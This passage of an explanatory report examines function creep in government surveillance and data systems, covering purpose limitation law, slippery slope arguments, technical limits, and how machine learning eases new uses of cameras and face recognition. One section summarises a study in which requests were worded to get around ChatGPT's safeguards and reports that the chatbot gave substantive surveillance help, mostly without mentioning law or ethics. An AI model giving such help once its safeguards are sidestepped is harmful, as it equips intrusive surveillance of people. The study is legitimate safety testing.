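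National security is the largest gap in these rules. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive exclude activities outside the scope of EU law, which include the work of national intelligence services. The American matching rules exempt matches made for foreign counterintelligence.

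The exemptions have limits. If the police use an intelligence system against ordinary crime, the AI Act applies to that use. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that telephone companies remain under EU law when a government orders them to hand data to its intelligence services. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption. It lists national security among the interests that can justify an intrusion, so a government still has to show that the intrusion has a clear basis in law and meets a real need. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test to secret service files.

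### An invented request for fraud scores

Suppose the benefits office described earlier, which scores 100,000 claims and checks the top 1,000, finds fraud in 150 of those 1,000. The immigration agency then asks for the scores of all foreign claimants to decide whose residence permits to review. The office's privacy notice mentions only paying benefits and detecting wrong claims.

In Europe, the GDPR governs the office's decision. Consent is no help, since people who need the money can hardly refuse freely. If no law provides for the transfer, the office must weigh the five factors:

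| Factor | The immigration agency's request |
|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Weak: a wrong claim and an invalid permit are separate matters |
| Context | Claimants had to supply the data to receive support |
| Nature of the data | The scores may reflect illness or disability |
| Consequences | A person could lose the right to live in the country |
| Safeguards | Replacing names with codes won't work, because the agency needs the names |

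The transfer fails on every factor. The score is also poor evidence for the new purpose, because it estimates the chance that a claim is wrong, and 850 of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims were not fraudulent. The Working Party reached a similar conclusion about giving police access to Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database. It called the purposes "entirely unrelated" and warned against stigmatizing a vulnerable group.

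The immigration agency could then ask parliament for a law. A law covering all the scores would be hard to defend as necessary, because the agency could get most of what it needs from the 150 confirmed cases. One limited to those cases would have a much better chance in court.

From December 2027 the AI Act should add another obstacle. Under the Act, assessing whether a foreigner poses a risk of irregular migration is a high-risk purpose, so an agency that used the fraud software for this would take on the provider's duties. The agency might argue that it had only received a list of numbers and had never used the software, and a court might accept this.

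If a US federal agency holds the scores, the Privacy Act does not stop it from sharing those of asylum seekers or people on temporary visas, because the Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. Other laws might still prevent the sharing.

To transfer permanent residents' records, the agency needs an exception. The exception for staff covers only the agency's own employees. The agency could publish a new routine use, but it would have to argue that reviewing immigration status is compatible with paying benefits. On Barnes and Bernstein's account, prosecuting benefit fraud would easily qualify as compatible. Immigration enforcement looks much harder to justify unless Congress has ordered the transfer.

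The act also allows disclosure to the immigration agency for an authorized law enforcement activity if the agency's head asks in writing and specifies the records and the activity. This provision suits a request about named suspects better than a request for everyone's scores. The matching rules probably would not apply, because the comparison is not meant to decide anyone's benefits. If the transfer was unlawful, a permanent resident could seek damages but would need another statute to stop it.

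The European rules protect everyone in the database, but many of the people the Privacy Act protects are citizens, who are of little interest to an immigration agency.

### Purposes that forbid very little

Critics object that organizations can describe a purpose so broadly that it rules out almost nothing. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) largely agree when it comes to stating the purpose, which they call an exercise in "skilled legal drafting". They write that a video service would be too vague if it said it collected data for "improving user experience", but would very likely pass if it described the same practice as collecting data to "provide personalized video recommendations".

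Defenders reply that regulators do not have to accept whatever a lawyer writes. The Working Party considered "IT-security purposes" and "future research" too vague without more detail. It wanted authorities faced with a misleading notice to work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. In 2014 the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop relying on "the provision of the Google service" as a purpose. Biega and Finck consider the compatibility rule a much stronger limit than the duty to state a purpose. Under that rule, a company that collects addresses for billing can't use them to recommend things nearby, however well it worded its stated purpose.

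This works well for companies if someone checks what they do, but Biega and Finck found virtually no means of comparing companies' stated purposes with their actual practices. It works less well when parliament has written the broad purpose, as with the Australian tax number and "taxation law", because the agency is acting lawfully and only a higher court can object. Reasonable expectations also change, because people get used to practices they would once have rejected, as Biega and Finck observe. Each successful extension may therefore make the next one look more compatible.

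### Machine learning and open-ended reuse

A second group of critics thinks purpose limitation forbids too much. Biega and Finck quote Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, who argued that big data can reach its potential only if organizations reuse data "for different purposes over and over again". Moerel and Prins concluded that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Machine learning can reveal uses for data that nobody foresaw when it was collected. Recordings from voice-operated devices, for example, might help predict a speaker's health.

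Biega and Finck reply that extra data brings diminishing returns, citing studies of search, translation, image recognition and product recommendations. The studies date from 2008 to 2021 and mostly concern how much data a system needs for its existing task, so they provide little evidence about the value of reusing data for a new one. Biega and Finck also acknowledge that cutting data can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

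A better reply is that European law already permits a good deal of reuse. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) stress that the GDPR has no rigid ban on further processing. Research and statistics count as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) confirms in draft guidelines that scientific researchers can skip the compatibility test, though they still need a lawful basis. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that someone who collects data for research can't assume that other uses are compatible.

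The exemption for statistics covers aggregate results, not decisions about particular people. A benefits office could use old claims to estimate how much fraud occurs in each region, but it could not rely on the exemption to choose whom to investigate. Biega and Finck suggest that training a general model might count as statistics even though applying it to an individual does not. The distinction is harder to make when a person's data both trains the model and produces that person's result.

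This distinction suits protective systems fairly well, because most of the harm occurs when someone acts on a result about a particular person. An agency could develop a model with reused data but would still need a law before using it on anyone. By then, however, it would have a working tool and a strong reason to ask for that law.

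## The case for technical limits and for not building

Once an agency has a working tool, a law against using it for something else has to hold every time someone wants to do so. Parliament can repeal the law, officials can reinterpret it, and if nobody checks, the people running the system can ignore it. Some critics conclude that a legal promise about future use gives little protection. Many security engineers who think so want systems that can't serve a new purpose because they never collect the data that purpose would need, keep it on the user's device, or soon delete it. Many civil liberties groups and some scholars want governments to ban or dismantle certain systems.

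The Moscow metro gives advocates of technical limits some reason to distrust legal ones. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Sfera, which the metro introduced so that riders could pay fares with their faces. According to reports cited in the paper, by 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before large holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts the handling, retention and transfer of biometric data but exempts law enforcement and intelligence work.

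Sania and colleagues conclude that operational safeguards such as search logs and human review are not enough on their own, because they depend on users' cooperation. They argue that developers should assume governments may repurpose what they build. The study looked for features that assist authoritarian practices and left to later research those that might prevent such practices. It is therefore better evidence that repurposing happens than of how often it happens.

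### Leaving out the data

The engineers' approach relies on data minimization, collecting and keeping no more data than a task needs. For example, a passport gate can compare a traveler's face with the passport photograph and then delete both images. Nobody can later search those images for everyone who passed through on a particular day, even if the law has changed to allow it. A gate that sent every face to a central server would work just as well for the traveler, but it would create a collection of images that the police could search.

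*Resistance Technologies* (2025) treats avoiding function creep as a central challenge for this kind of engineering. It criticizes "privacy by design", the field's best-known slogan, because Ann Cavoukian, in the principles she published under that name, told engineers that privacy was important but not what to build. Engineers have since become more specific. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a review of the research literature, found that they minimized data mainly by processing it locally, as some contact-tracing apps did during the pandemic, and by controlling what left the device. They relied less on cleaning up data after collecting it.

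*AUTOPSY* (2025) applies both methods to cars. In one arrangement, software in the car gives an app only the result of a calculation, so an insurer might learn a driver's monthly mileage without seeing any trips. It also proposes encrypting data so that only organizations with a legitimate purpose can decrypt it. This protects less well against function creep, because an insurer that can decrypt trip records to investigate a crash can also use them to set prices.

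*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) presents a more formal version for secrets such as the credentials that authorize a payment. It requires that use outside the intended purpose be "ruled out, refused, or attributed", depending on how strict the system is. In the paper's payment example, the system permits a payment only if it goes to a specified merchant or one of its outlets, does not exceed a maximum amount and falls within a time window. If a parent authorizes a child to spend $50 at a pharmacy on Friday, the system would refuse a payment of $60, or any payment on Saturday, but it would let the child buy $50 worth of candy instead of medicine.

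The paper acknowledges that its proofs assume the declared purpose matches what the person actually wanted, which cryptography can't guarantee. This gap between declared and intended purpose is wider for most protective systems. An engineer can write "$50 on Friday" as a rule, but would struggle to write one that lets the police look for a kidnapper and stops them from looking for a demonstrator.

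Deletion has a similar limit. Some face recognition cameras discard the image of anyone who does not match the watchlist. This protects passersby from later searches, but the police can still add new people to the watchlist.

### How one step leads to another

Supporters of bans have to explain why a government should refuse a system that seems acceptable today. Many answer that it will lead to something worse, an argument that opponents often dismiss as a slippery slope fallacy. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines when such an argument is sound. It defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision you oppose.

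The first step may lower the cost of the second. Volokh imagines a city voting on street cameras. One group of voters wants no cameras, another wants them only without face recognition or permanent archives, and a third wants cameras with both. Thirty percent of the voters in the second and third groups will vote against any cameras as long as the city still has to pay for them.

| What voters want | Share of voters | Vote for plain cameras at full cost | Vote for the additions once cameras exist |
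|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with both additions | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favor | | 56% | 60% |

The complete system would have lost with 42 percent of the vote if someone had proposed it at the start. But it wins both votes when it is introduced in two steps, with help from people who wanted only plain cameras and opposed the complete system.

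The first step may also change attitudes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialed. When Congress debated similar tracking of email and web use in 2001, most people on both sides argued about how closely it resembled the telephone practice, and few asked whether the court had been right about telephones. Volokh points out that people who have no time to study police powers may reasonably treat the legality of a practice as some evidence that it is acceptable.

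Finally, the first step may shift **political power**, because a new agency or program has employees and contractors who benefit if it grows. Volokh cites California's prison guards, who gave $425,000 to the governor's campaign in 1994. The governor supported longer sentences, which would require thousands more guards. A police face recognition unit and its supplier would have a similar interest in new uses.

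In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman emphasize that slippery slopes in law and public policy involve the reasons people give for a policy as well as the actions they take. If a city installs cameras because "the police should have whatever helps them solve crimes", it has already accepted a reason for adding face recognition. A narrower reason, such as deterring robberies at one station, would commit the city to less.

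### When the argument fails

A slippery slope argument is a fallacy if it treats the second step as inevitable. Volokh claims only that the first step can make the second more likely, depending on the facts. Suppose 35 percent of the voters in the camera example wanted only plain cameras and 45 percent wanted the additions. The cameras would still win with 56 percent of the vote, but the additions would lose with 45 percent. The cost argument therefore works only if enough people already want the second step and are held back by its price.

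The argument about attitudes is weaker where people have firm views or distrust the lawmakers who took the first step. A first step can also make a second less likely, for example by provoking opponents to organize.

Volokh disputes another common reply, that a democracy able to stop now will be able to stop later, on the grounds that different people will be deciding. The voters who want plain cameras can stop the project today by joining those who want none, but once the cameras are up, the two groups together have only 40 percent of the vote.

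It is harder to show that the second step would not have happened without the first. Volokh wanted to include historical case studies but left them out because this is so difficult to establish. Tampa's experience fits the cost mechanism, since the police added face recognition to cameras the city already had. But the council was evenly split, and one more vote against the system could have stopped it. Australia's experience is a warning for supporters of bans. Refusing the first step did little good there, because the tax number came to do much of what the abandoned Australia Card was meant to do.

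Anyone who wants to ban a system on these grounds should therefore be able to name the later use they fear, explain how the system makes it more likely, and say why the government could not easily do the same thing without the system. A citywide network of face recognition cameras seems to pass this test, because tracking everyone in public would be extremely expensive without one. Treasury's use of death records does not, since it's hard to think of an oppressive use that it makes more likely.

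### Bans and dismantling

Some supporters of bans don't rely on a slippery slope. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, argues that mass surveillance does harm even when it works as intended, because people who know they are being watched censor themselves and conform. Its main examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were both once illegal and widely considered immoral. Attitudes changed partly because some people could break the rules and show others that little harm followed. If a system had caught every offense, that change might never have happened.

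Schneier and Penney want bans on facial recognition and other identification technology, along with limits on tracking and data retention. Their argument is strongest against a system that enforces every minor rule and weaker against one that searches only for kidnappers. They do not measure how much people change their behavior under surveillance.

Distrust of law is an awkward reason to support a ban, because a ban is also a law that parliament can repeal. Volokh's cost mechanism suggests why a ban might still last longer than a restriction on use. A government that repeals a restriction can use the existing system immediately, but one that repeals a ban still has to find the money, buy equipment and train staff, which gives opponents time to object. Under a ban, there is also no agency whose employees would lobby for new powers, although companies hoping to sell the technology may lobby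 anyway.

Governments rarely dismantle systems they have built. Of the six that Sania and colleagues studied, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck was the only one officials had formally dismantled. It looked for welfare fraud, and in testing it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others. After bias audits, the city also had data showing that the system performed worse than the existing process. The study recommends setting minimum performance standards before a pilot begins, so that officials can withdraw without embarrassment. This is sensible advice, but it would not remove a system that works well but does harm, the kind that most worries supporters of bans.

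### Making creep detectable and reversible

A proposal from China falls between these views. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system for AI agents, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system is meant to let the authorities trace a harmful agent to the person behind it while hiding that person from the businesses the agent deals with. The research team includes people from the organizations that built and operate the system.

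The system splits the information needed to trace an agent to its owner between two government agencies. A person proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, which gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name. The center links this number to the person's agents, so neither agency knows both the person's name and which agents are theirs. To trace an agent, a legal authority must make the center hand over the number and then make the ministry identify the person it belongs to.

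He and colleagues concede that this can't prevent function creep. An authority that begins by tracing serious criminals might move on to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance, and the system would work equally well for all of them. They admit that a cryptographic design requiring several bodies to cooperate before identifying anyone would resist abuse better, but the state would probably appoint those bodies too.

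Since design can't prevent the problem, they want institutions to make it detectable and reversible. They propose an independent oversight body with enforcement power, regular reviews with sunset clauses on the authority to trace, and published statistics on how often tracing occurs. If the annual number of traces rose from 200 to 20,000, the public would at least know that something had changed. The statistics would be more useful if they also gave the reason for each trace, because an authority could keep the total steady while tracing fewer people for murder and more for unpaid fines.

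Detection also conflicts with the privacy the system offers. Each agency may log its own half of a trace, but no supervisor can currently combine the logs, since anyone who could do so would be able to identify people. Comparing them would require an oversight body, which He and colleagues describe as a needed reform. Reversal is also limited, because Parliament can let a tracing power expire but can't make someone anonymous again after the police have learned their name.

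They do not say whether Chinese courts can restrain the tracing authority. Where courts cannot, the conclusion under their own framework is "do not deploy escrow here" (escrow is their term for leaving the means of identification with the state). For such countries, the middle proposal therefore amounts to a recommendation not to build the system.

### Lost protection, substitutes and updates

The main drawback of all these limits is the protection people give up. Police who delete recordings every day have no footage of a robbery that someone reports a week later. If the Social Security Administration had built its death file so that no other agency could use it, Treasury would have lost most of the $113.5 million benefit it reported for 2024. Volokh describes a related problem, the "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a useful measure fails because voters fear what might follow.

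Volokh's remedy is a firm constitutional limit on the later step, which would let worried voters accept the first step. This will not persuade people who distrust legal limits, but Volokh also mentions a technical one, in which a city deliberately buys cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. The city would keep most of the protection and would have to pay for new equipment if it later wanted face recognition.

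Bans can also push buyers toward less regulated substitutes. Businesses and homeowners' associations in the United States own license plate cameras and share data with the police informally, which helps officers avoid legal limits on their own systems. Cities that cancel one company's cameras may buy another's. A writer quoted in Schneier on Security's *July 2026 Archives* (2026) compares this to a gambling addict switching betting companies. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by banning practices instead of products and by covering data that police get from others. The EU's ban on face databases built from internet pictures, for example, applies to companies as well as governments. A broader ban prevents more substitution but also more legitimate uses.

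The engineers' approach is also vulnerable, because a supplier can change a design with a software update. Critics made this point about Apple's plan to scan photos on people's phones. An update could make the passport gate keep the faces it now deletes, and travelers would not notice. The update couldn't recover images already deleted, so earlier travelers would still be protected. To protect later travelers, someone outside the agency has to inspect each update and be able to block it. Hardware limits are harder to remove. If a camera's picture is too coarse to identify a face, the police have to replace the camera to identify people, and they may need to ask the council for the money.

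## Does machine learning make new uses easier?

A camera whose resolution is too low to identify a face limits the police because any new use would need new equipment. Machine learning could weaken such limits if one model can do jobs that used to need separate tools. But it might make little difference if governments would extend systems for political reasons whatever technology they had.

In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say. He predicts an "era of mass spying". His essay with Penney, published on *Schneier on Security*, treats AI surveillance as a policy choice that societies can refuse. The two claims are compatible, since a technology can make a practice easier and still leave politicians to decide whether to allow it. It is harder to tell whether politicians and officials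 decide differently once the practice is easier.

### An object search that also finds people

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025), a study of instance search. In instance search, police submit a picture of a particular object, such as a suspect's car, and software looks for every appearance of it in a collection of footage. A police force that did not want to track people might train such a system only on pictures of objects. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether that precaution works.

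The software cuts each object out of its background. A model then turns the cutout into an embedding of 512 numbers, which the system stores in a searchable index. When an officer submits a picture, the system converts it the same way and returns the stored objects with the most similar numbers.

During training, the model incurs a penalty when two views of the same object get dissimilar embeddings, or when two different objects get similar ones. For a single picture *i*, this penalty, called the multi-similarity loss, is:

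$$L_i=\frac{\ln(1+A_i)}{\alpha}+\frac{\ln(1+B_i)}{\beta}$$

It depends on two sums, the first over pictures *p* in a set *P* and the second over pictures *n* in a set *N*:

$$A_i=\sum_{p\in P}e^{\alpha(b-s_{ip})},\qquad B_i=\sum_{n\in N}e^{\beta(s_{in}-b)}$$

Training reduces the average penalty over a batch of pictures. Here *s* is the similarity between the embeddings of two pictures, with a maximum of 1. The set *P* contains pictures of the same object as *i* that the model has trouble matching to *i*. The set *N* contains pictures of other objects that the model might confuse with *i*. The number *b* is a reference level of similarity, and α and β control how strongly training concentrates on the worst cases.

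Suppose *b* is 0.5 and α is 2. Two pictures of the same car with a similarity of 0.3 add about 1.5 to the first sum, while two with a similarity of 0.9 add about 0.45. The pair that the model failed to match therefore has more influence on training. In the second sum the sign is reversed, so the pairs that add the most are different objects to which the model gives a high similarity.

The formula rewards any feature that helps tell apart things of the same kind, and it doesn't refer to cars or people. Many of the features it rewards also distinguish people.

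To test this, Nguyen and colleagues made two training sets of about 93,000 pictures each from YouTube clips, one with 1,792 people in it and one with none. They trained four types of model on each set, then had the models search for people in other clips. This task, called person re-identification, links a person's appearances across images without necessarily revealing a name.

They scored the models by mean average precision. For each search, the model ranks the stored images by similarity. For each correct image, they calculated what share of the images ranked up to and including it are correct, and then averaged those shares. If there are two correct images, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75 percent. The model's score is the mean over all searches.

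The best model trained without people scored 87.2 percent on the YouTube clips, compared with 89.7 percent when its training set included people. The fullest set of results is for a model called CLIP:

| Mean average precision in finding people | YouTube clips | CUHK03, a surveillance-style test | Market-1501, a surveillance-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before this training | 68.3% | 22.9% | 14.7% |
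| After training with people | 88.7% | 34.7% | 26.3% |
| After training without people | 86.8% | 33.8% | 23.5% |
| Trained from scratch without people | 78.4% | 19.6% | 17.7% |

The 87.2 percent figure probably overstates how useful the accidental ability is. The best models had already learned from other pictures before this experiment, and CLIP could already find people fairly well. The model trained from scratch is a cleaner test, and its score of 78.4 percent is still high. But on low-resolution images like those from surveillance cameras, the models trained without examples of people scored only about 18 to 35 percent. The experiment also assumed that the first stage had cut out every object perfectly.

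However, the result is strong evidence that the precaution does little. Leaving people out of the training pictures lowered the scores by only a few points, even on the surveillance-style images.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried two safeguards on CLIP. With index exclusion, a detector labels each object, and the system leaves anything labeled "person" out of the searchable index. This cut the score for finding people in the YouTube clips from 86.8 to 4.4 percent and hardly affected searches for objects. The other safeguard, confusion loss, adds a penalty during training whenever pictures of the same person get similar embeddings. Together, the safeguards cut the score for people to 1.7 percent, while the score for objects fell from 89.9 to 82.0 percent.

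Index exclusion fails whenever the detector mistakes a person for something else, and if it makes that mistake more often with some groups, those groups get less protection. An agency that wants to search for people could also turn index exclusion off, since it is a filter in the agency's own software. Searches that do not obviously show a person can partly get around confusion loss. Confusion loss also requires training on pictures of people, so a developer has to give up the original precaution to use it.

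Nguyen and colleagues cite their finding as an example of function creep. This slightly overstates the case, because the system's purpose does not change until someone uses it to find people. But police who bought an object search system might already have a crude tool for finding people, and could try it without asking for money. The law might not prevent this either. European data protection rules apply once the footage shows people, but Nguyen and colleagues think matching people by features that change, such as clothing, probably does not count as biometric identification. If so, the AI Act's high-risk rules might not cover it.

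### Where the extra abilities come from

The idea goes back to *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019), which used "overlearning" to mean that a model learns abilities its training task did not require. Song and Shmatikov trained a small neural network to classify faces as male or female. A second program then tried to predict other facts about each person from the network's internal representation of their face. This program identified the right person out of 500 about 34 percent of the time, against 1.4 percent for guessing. On another collection of faces, it identified race correctly 62 percent of the time, against 43 percent for guessing, and did almost as well when the network had been trained only on faces of one race.

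The researchers also retrained their networks for new tasks, using 2 to 10 percent as much data as in the original training. The network first trained to recognize gender became 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying people than one trained from scratch on the same small dataset. With medical records, though, retraining had almost no advantage over starting from scratch.

Song and Shmatikov's results on removing unwanted abilities are mixed, although they argue that removal either fails or damages the original task. In a test with photographs of places, one method removed nearly all the unwanted information and lowered accuracy by less than two points. With faces, the same method left much of it in place.

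They conclude that regulators should control how people apply models, because nobody can list everything a model has learned. This is a problem for purpose limitation, since a developer can't disclose a use it doesn't know is possible. A rule about what officials may do with a model's output avoids this problem.

### Searching video in plain language

Older video software could find only what its developers had trained it to find. If police wanted to search for people on crutches, someone had to collect and label pictures, train a detector, test it and install it. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, explains why newer models make this work unnecessary. Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together. Such a model might find a zebra without having been trained on pictures of zebras,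 because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

In a common design, the software converts both stretches of video and an officer's sentence into embeddings, then returns the clips whose embeddings are closest to the sentence's. The officer can ask a new question just by writing a new sentence. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a republished Financial Times investigation, contrasts this with older tools that offered "a few dozen preset searches". Intelligence officers can now search for two men handing over a bag, or for a recently repainted vehicle. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) identifies this ability to ask questions in ordinary language as the interesting development.

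Analyzing video with machine learning is also cheap. Stanley put the price for one commercial model at roughly 10 cents an hour in early 2025. At that rate, a full day of footage from 1,000 cameras would cost $2,400.

When each kind of search needed its own detector, someone had to approve a purchase, and a city council or a journalist might have noticed. With plain-language search, an officer can decide on a new use and start it by typing a sentence, as with the vehicle searches that some license plate networks offer. But typed searches are easy to log, and a supervisor would learn far more from an entry such as "people leaving the mosque" than from "an investigation".

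The results are still unreliable. Stanley cites a test by IPVM, a firm that studies the surveillance industry, in which one security product produced some results that were "incredibly impressive" and others that were "incredibly bad". A police force could still adopt a new use because of the impressive results.

China's experience suggests that new uses begin with political decisions. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* describes how local authorities are adding text search and automatic behavior alerts to millions of old cameras. They began after the public security minister issued a directive in 2024, following a series of violent attacks. The old network was good at finding people already on a watchlist but rarely spotted anyone else. Some agencies keep their cameras and replace only the computers that process the video.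 The minister gave the authorities a motive, but without this technology they would have needed a huge number of people to watch the footage.

A case from the 2026 war with Iran is stronger evidence that the technology itself matters. According to The Irish Times, Israeli intelligence used AI to search footage from Tehran's traffic cameras, which helped it locate the meeting where an attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran also had the motive and had hacked security cameras in Israel, but it got limited use from them because it could not process the stream of images.

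This comparison is rough because it relies largely on accounts from unnamed officials and because Israel had other advantages, including human sources. Israel's advanced surveillance had also failed to find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, whom soldiers killed in a chance encounter in 2024.

### Technical advice from a chatbot

People who want to adapt a system also need to know how. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026), Hussain and Vincent tested how much of this knowledge a consumer chatbot would provide. They wrote 110 requests in seven categories, including camera networks, surveillance code, profiling of individuals, and disinformation and censorship. Half were plain and half were worded to get around the chatbot's safeguards. They submitted each request to the public version of ChatGPT in a fresh session without logging in, and one person judged whether the answer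 gave substantive help.

ChatGPT gave such help for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones, or 73 of 110 overall. The rate ranged from 44 percent for disinformation and censorship to 92 percent for requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. Of the 40 helpful answers to adversarial requests, 35 neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive alternative.

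These figures do not measure how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general, because Hussain and Vincent developed their requests by trial and error. The plain and adversarial requests also involved different scenarios, so the gap between their results does not measure how well the adversarial wording worked. Two AI models that scored the same answers agreed with the human scorer 85 to 96 percent of the time, which suggests the scoring was reliable. But the tests ran from March to May 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose which version of the model answered.

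Nobody tried the same tasks with a search engine, which is a more serious limitation for the question here. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, but argue that a chatbot adds something by combining it, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. This seems likely to help a small police force more than a national intelligence agency with its own engineers, but the study did not measure it.

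They also describe a real case. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for monitoring social media for protests. This fits the political explanation because the people behind the accounts already had the aim and at least part of the tool.

### One false match in 100,000

Machine learning can also make a new use look more reliable than it is. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If someone who is not in the gallery (the collection of faces it searches) walks past, the expected number of false matches is 0.01 for a gallery of 1,000 faces and 10 for a gallery of one million.

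NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the chance of at least one false match, where *f* is the false match rate per comparison and *N* is the number of faces:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 42,000 | 0.42 | 34% |
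| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to most search algorithms. NIST warns that a significant minority work differently, and some of these keep the false match rate steady as the gallery grows. An operator can also reduce false matches by raising the match threshold, but the system will then miss more people who are in the gallery.

A face recognition system can search a much larger gallery and still miss few people. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated airport boarding with galleries of the 420 people expected on a flight. They set the threshold so that only one in 3,333 searches for someone not in the gallery would produce a match. When they enlarged the gallery to 42,000 people and kept that rate, algorithms often missed about three times as many travelers, but the most accurate still missed fewer than 1 percent.

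The US government has since reused photographs from this setting for immigration enforcement. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, reports that immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their faces. The app apparently draws on photos from several traveler programs, including the service that matches passengers at boarding gates. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can search a collection of 200 million images.

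In the boarding test, one false match per 3,333 searches, each against 420 people, implies about one per 1.4 million comparisons. At the same threshold, NIST's simple formula predicts about 140 false matches for each search of 200 million images. The app may well use a stricter threshold or a different kind of algorithm, but nobody can infer its accuracy from the boarding test.

Face recognition at a boarding gate and on a street differs in gallery size, but also in how many of the people scanned are in the gallery. Almost everyone at the gate is on the passenger list, so a match is nearly always right, but few people on a street are on any watchlist. If cameras compare 100,000 passersby with a watchlist of 1,000, a false match rate of 1 percent per search produces about 1,000 false alarms. If ten of the passersby are on the watchlist and the cameras catch all of them, about 99 percent of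 the alarms are still wrong.

The photographs also differ, because passengers stop and face the camera, while an agent in the street may get a poor angle or bad light. Old reference photos make matching harder too. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes an earlier round of tests in which 45 of 105 algorithms were over 99 percent accurate with 1.6 million good police photographs. Only three stayed above 99 percent with 3 million images and a gap of at least 12 years between photographs.

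Finally, a mistake by the police can be far worse than one at the gate, which usually means that an airline employee checks a passport. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

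An agency that extends a system therefore needs to test it again under the new conditions. According to a WIRED investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, Mobile Fortify was not designed to identify people reliably in the street, and was approved only after the Department of Homeland Security abandoned its own privacy rules. Abandoning them was a political decision that nothing in the software required. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that by June 2026 ICE was planning to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

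### Growth without machine learning

The best argument against blaming AI for function creep is that governments extended older databases just as far without AI. Australia extended its tax number to pensions, and Denmark extended its DNA database to burglary cases. The asylum database Eurodac also began to gain new uses before modern AI.

Those systems could also expand beyond what the evidence for their accuracy covers. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, an article on automation in policing, argues that trust in fingerprint matching dates from a time when investigators compared prints from a crime scene with those of a few suspects. The EU's newer Entry/Exit System collects travelers' fingerprints on a far larger scale and was expected to affect 295 million people in 2025.

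Function creep clearly does not require machine learning, but technology can still matter. The Danish extension, for instance, depended on a new laboratory technique. Many of the older extensions also left a public record, because parliaments in Denmark and Australia had to amend laws. When police type a new sentence into a video search, there may be no record outside the force. The evidence so far suggests that machine learning makes some extensions easier to carry out and harder to notice, while politics largely determines which ones governments want.

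A better test would compare similar agencies that get the technology at different times. Suppose 60 cities have ordinary street cameras under the same state law, and their supplier adds plain-language search when it renews each city's contract. Thirty contracts expire this year and the other thirty in two years. Because the dates were fixed long ago, they should have little to do with how much each city's police want new powers. Researchers could count the new purposes, users and target groups in each city, and record how many went through a public decision.

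If politics alone explains the new uses, the two groups should extend their systems at about the same rate until the second group gets the upgrade. If machine learning matters, the first group should move ahead, especially with uses that nobody had budgeted for. Comparing cities that chose the technology with cities that did not would be weak evidence, because the cities that chose it may have already wanted the new uses. The researchers would also need records of how officers used the cameras before the upgrade, which many cities may not have kept.

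## Does a vote by lawmakers legitimize new uses of border databases and public cameras?

European lawmakers created Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in 2000. They extended it by replacing the law behind it in 2013 and 2024, and published their reasons each time. If a vote is enough to make a new use legitimate, Eurodac's extensions should be easy to defend.

### Eurodac under three laws

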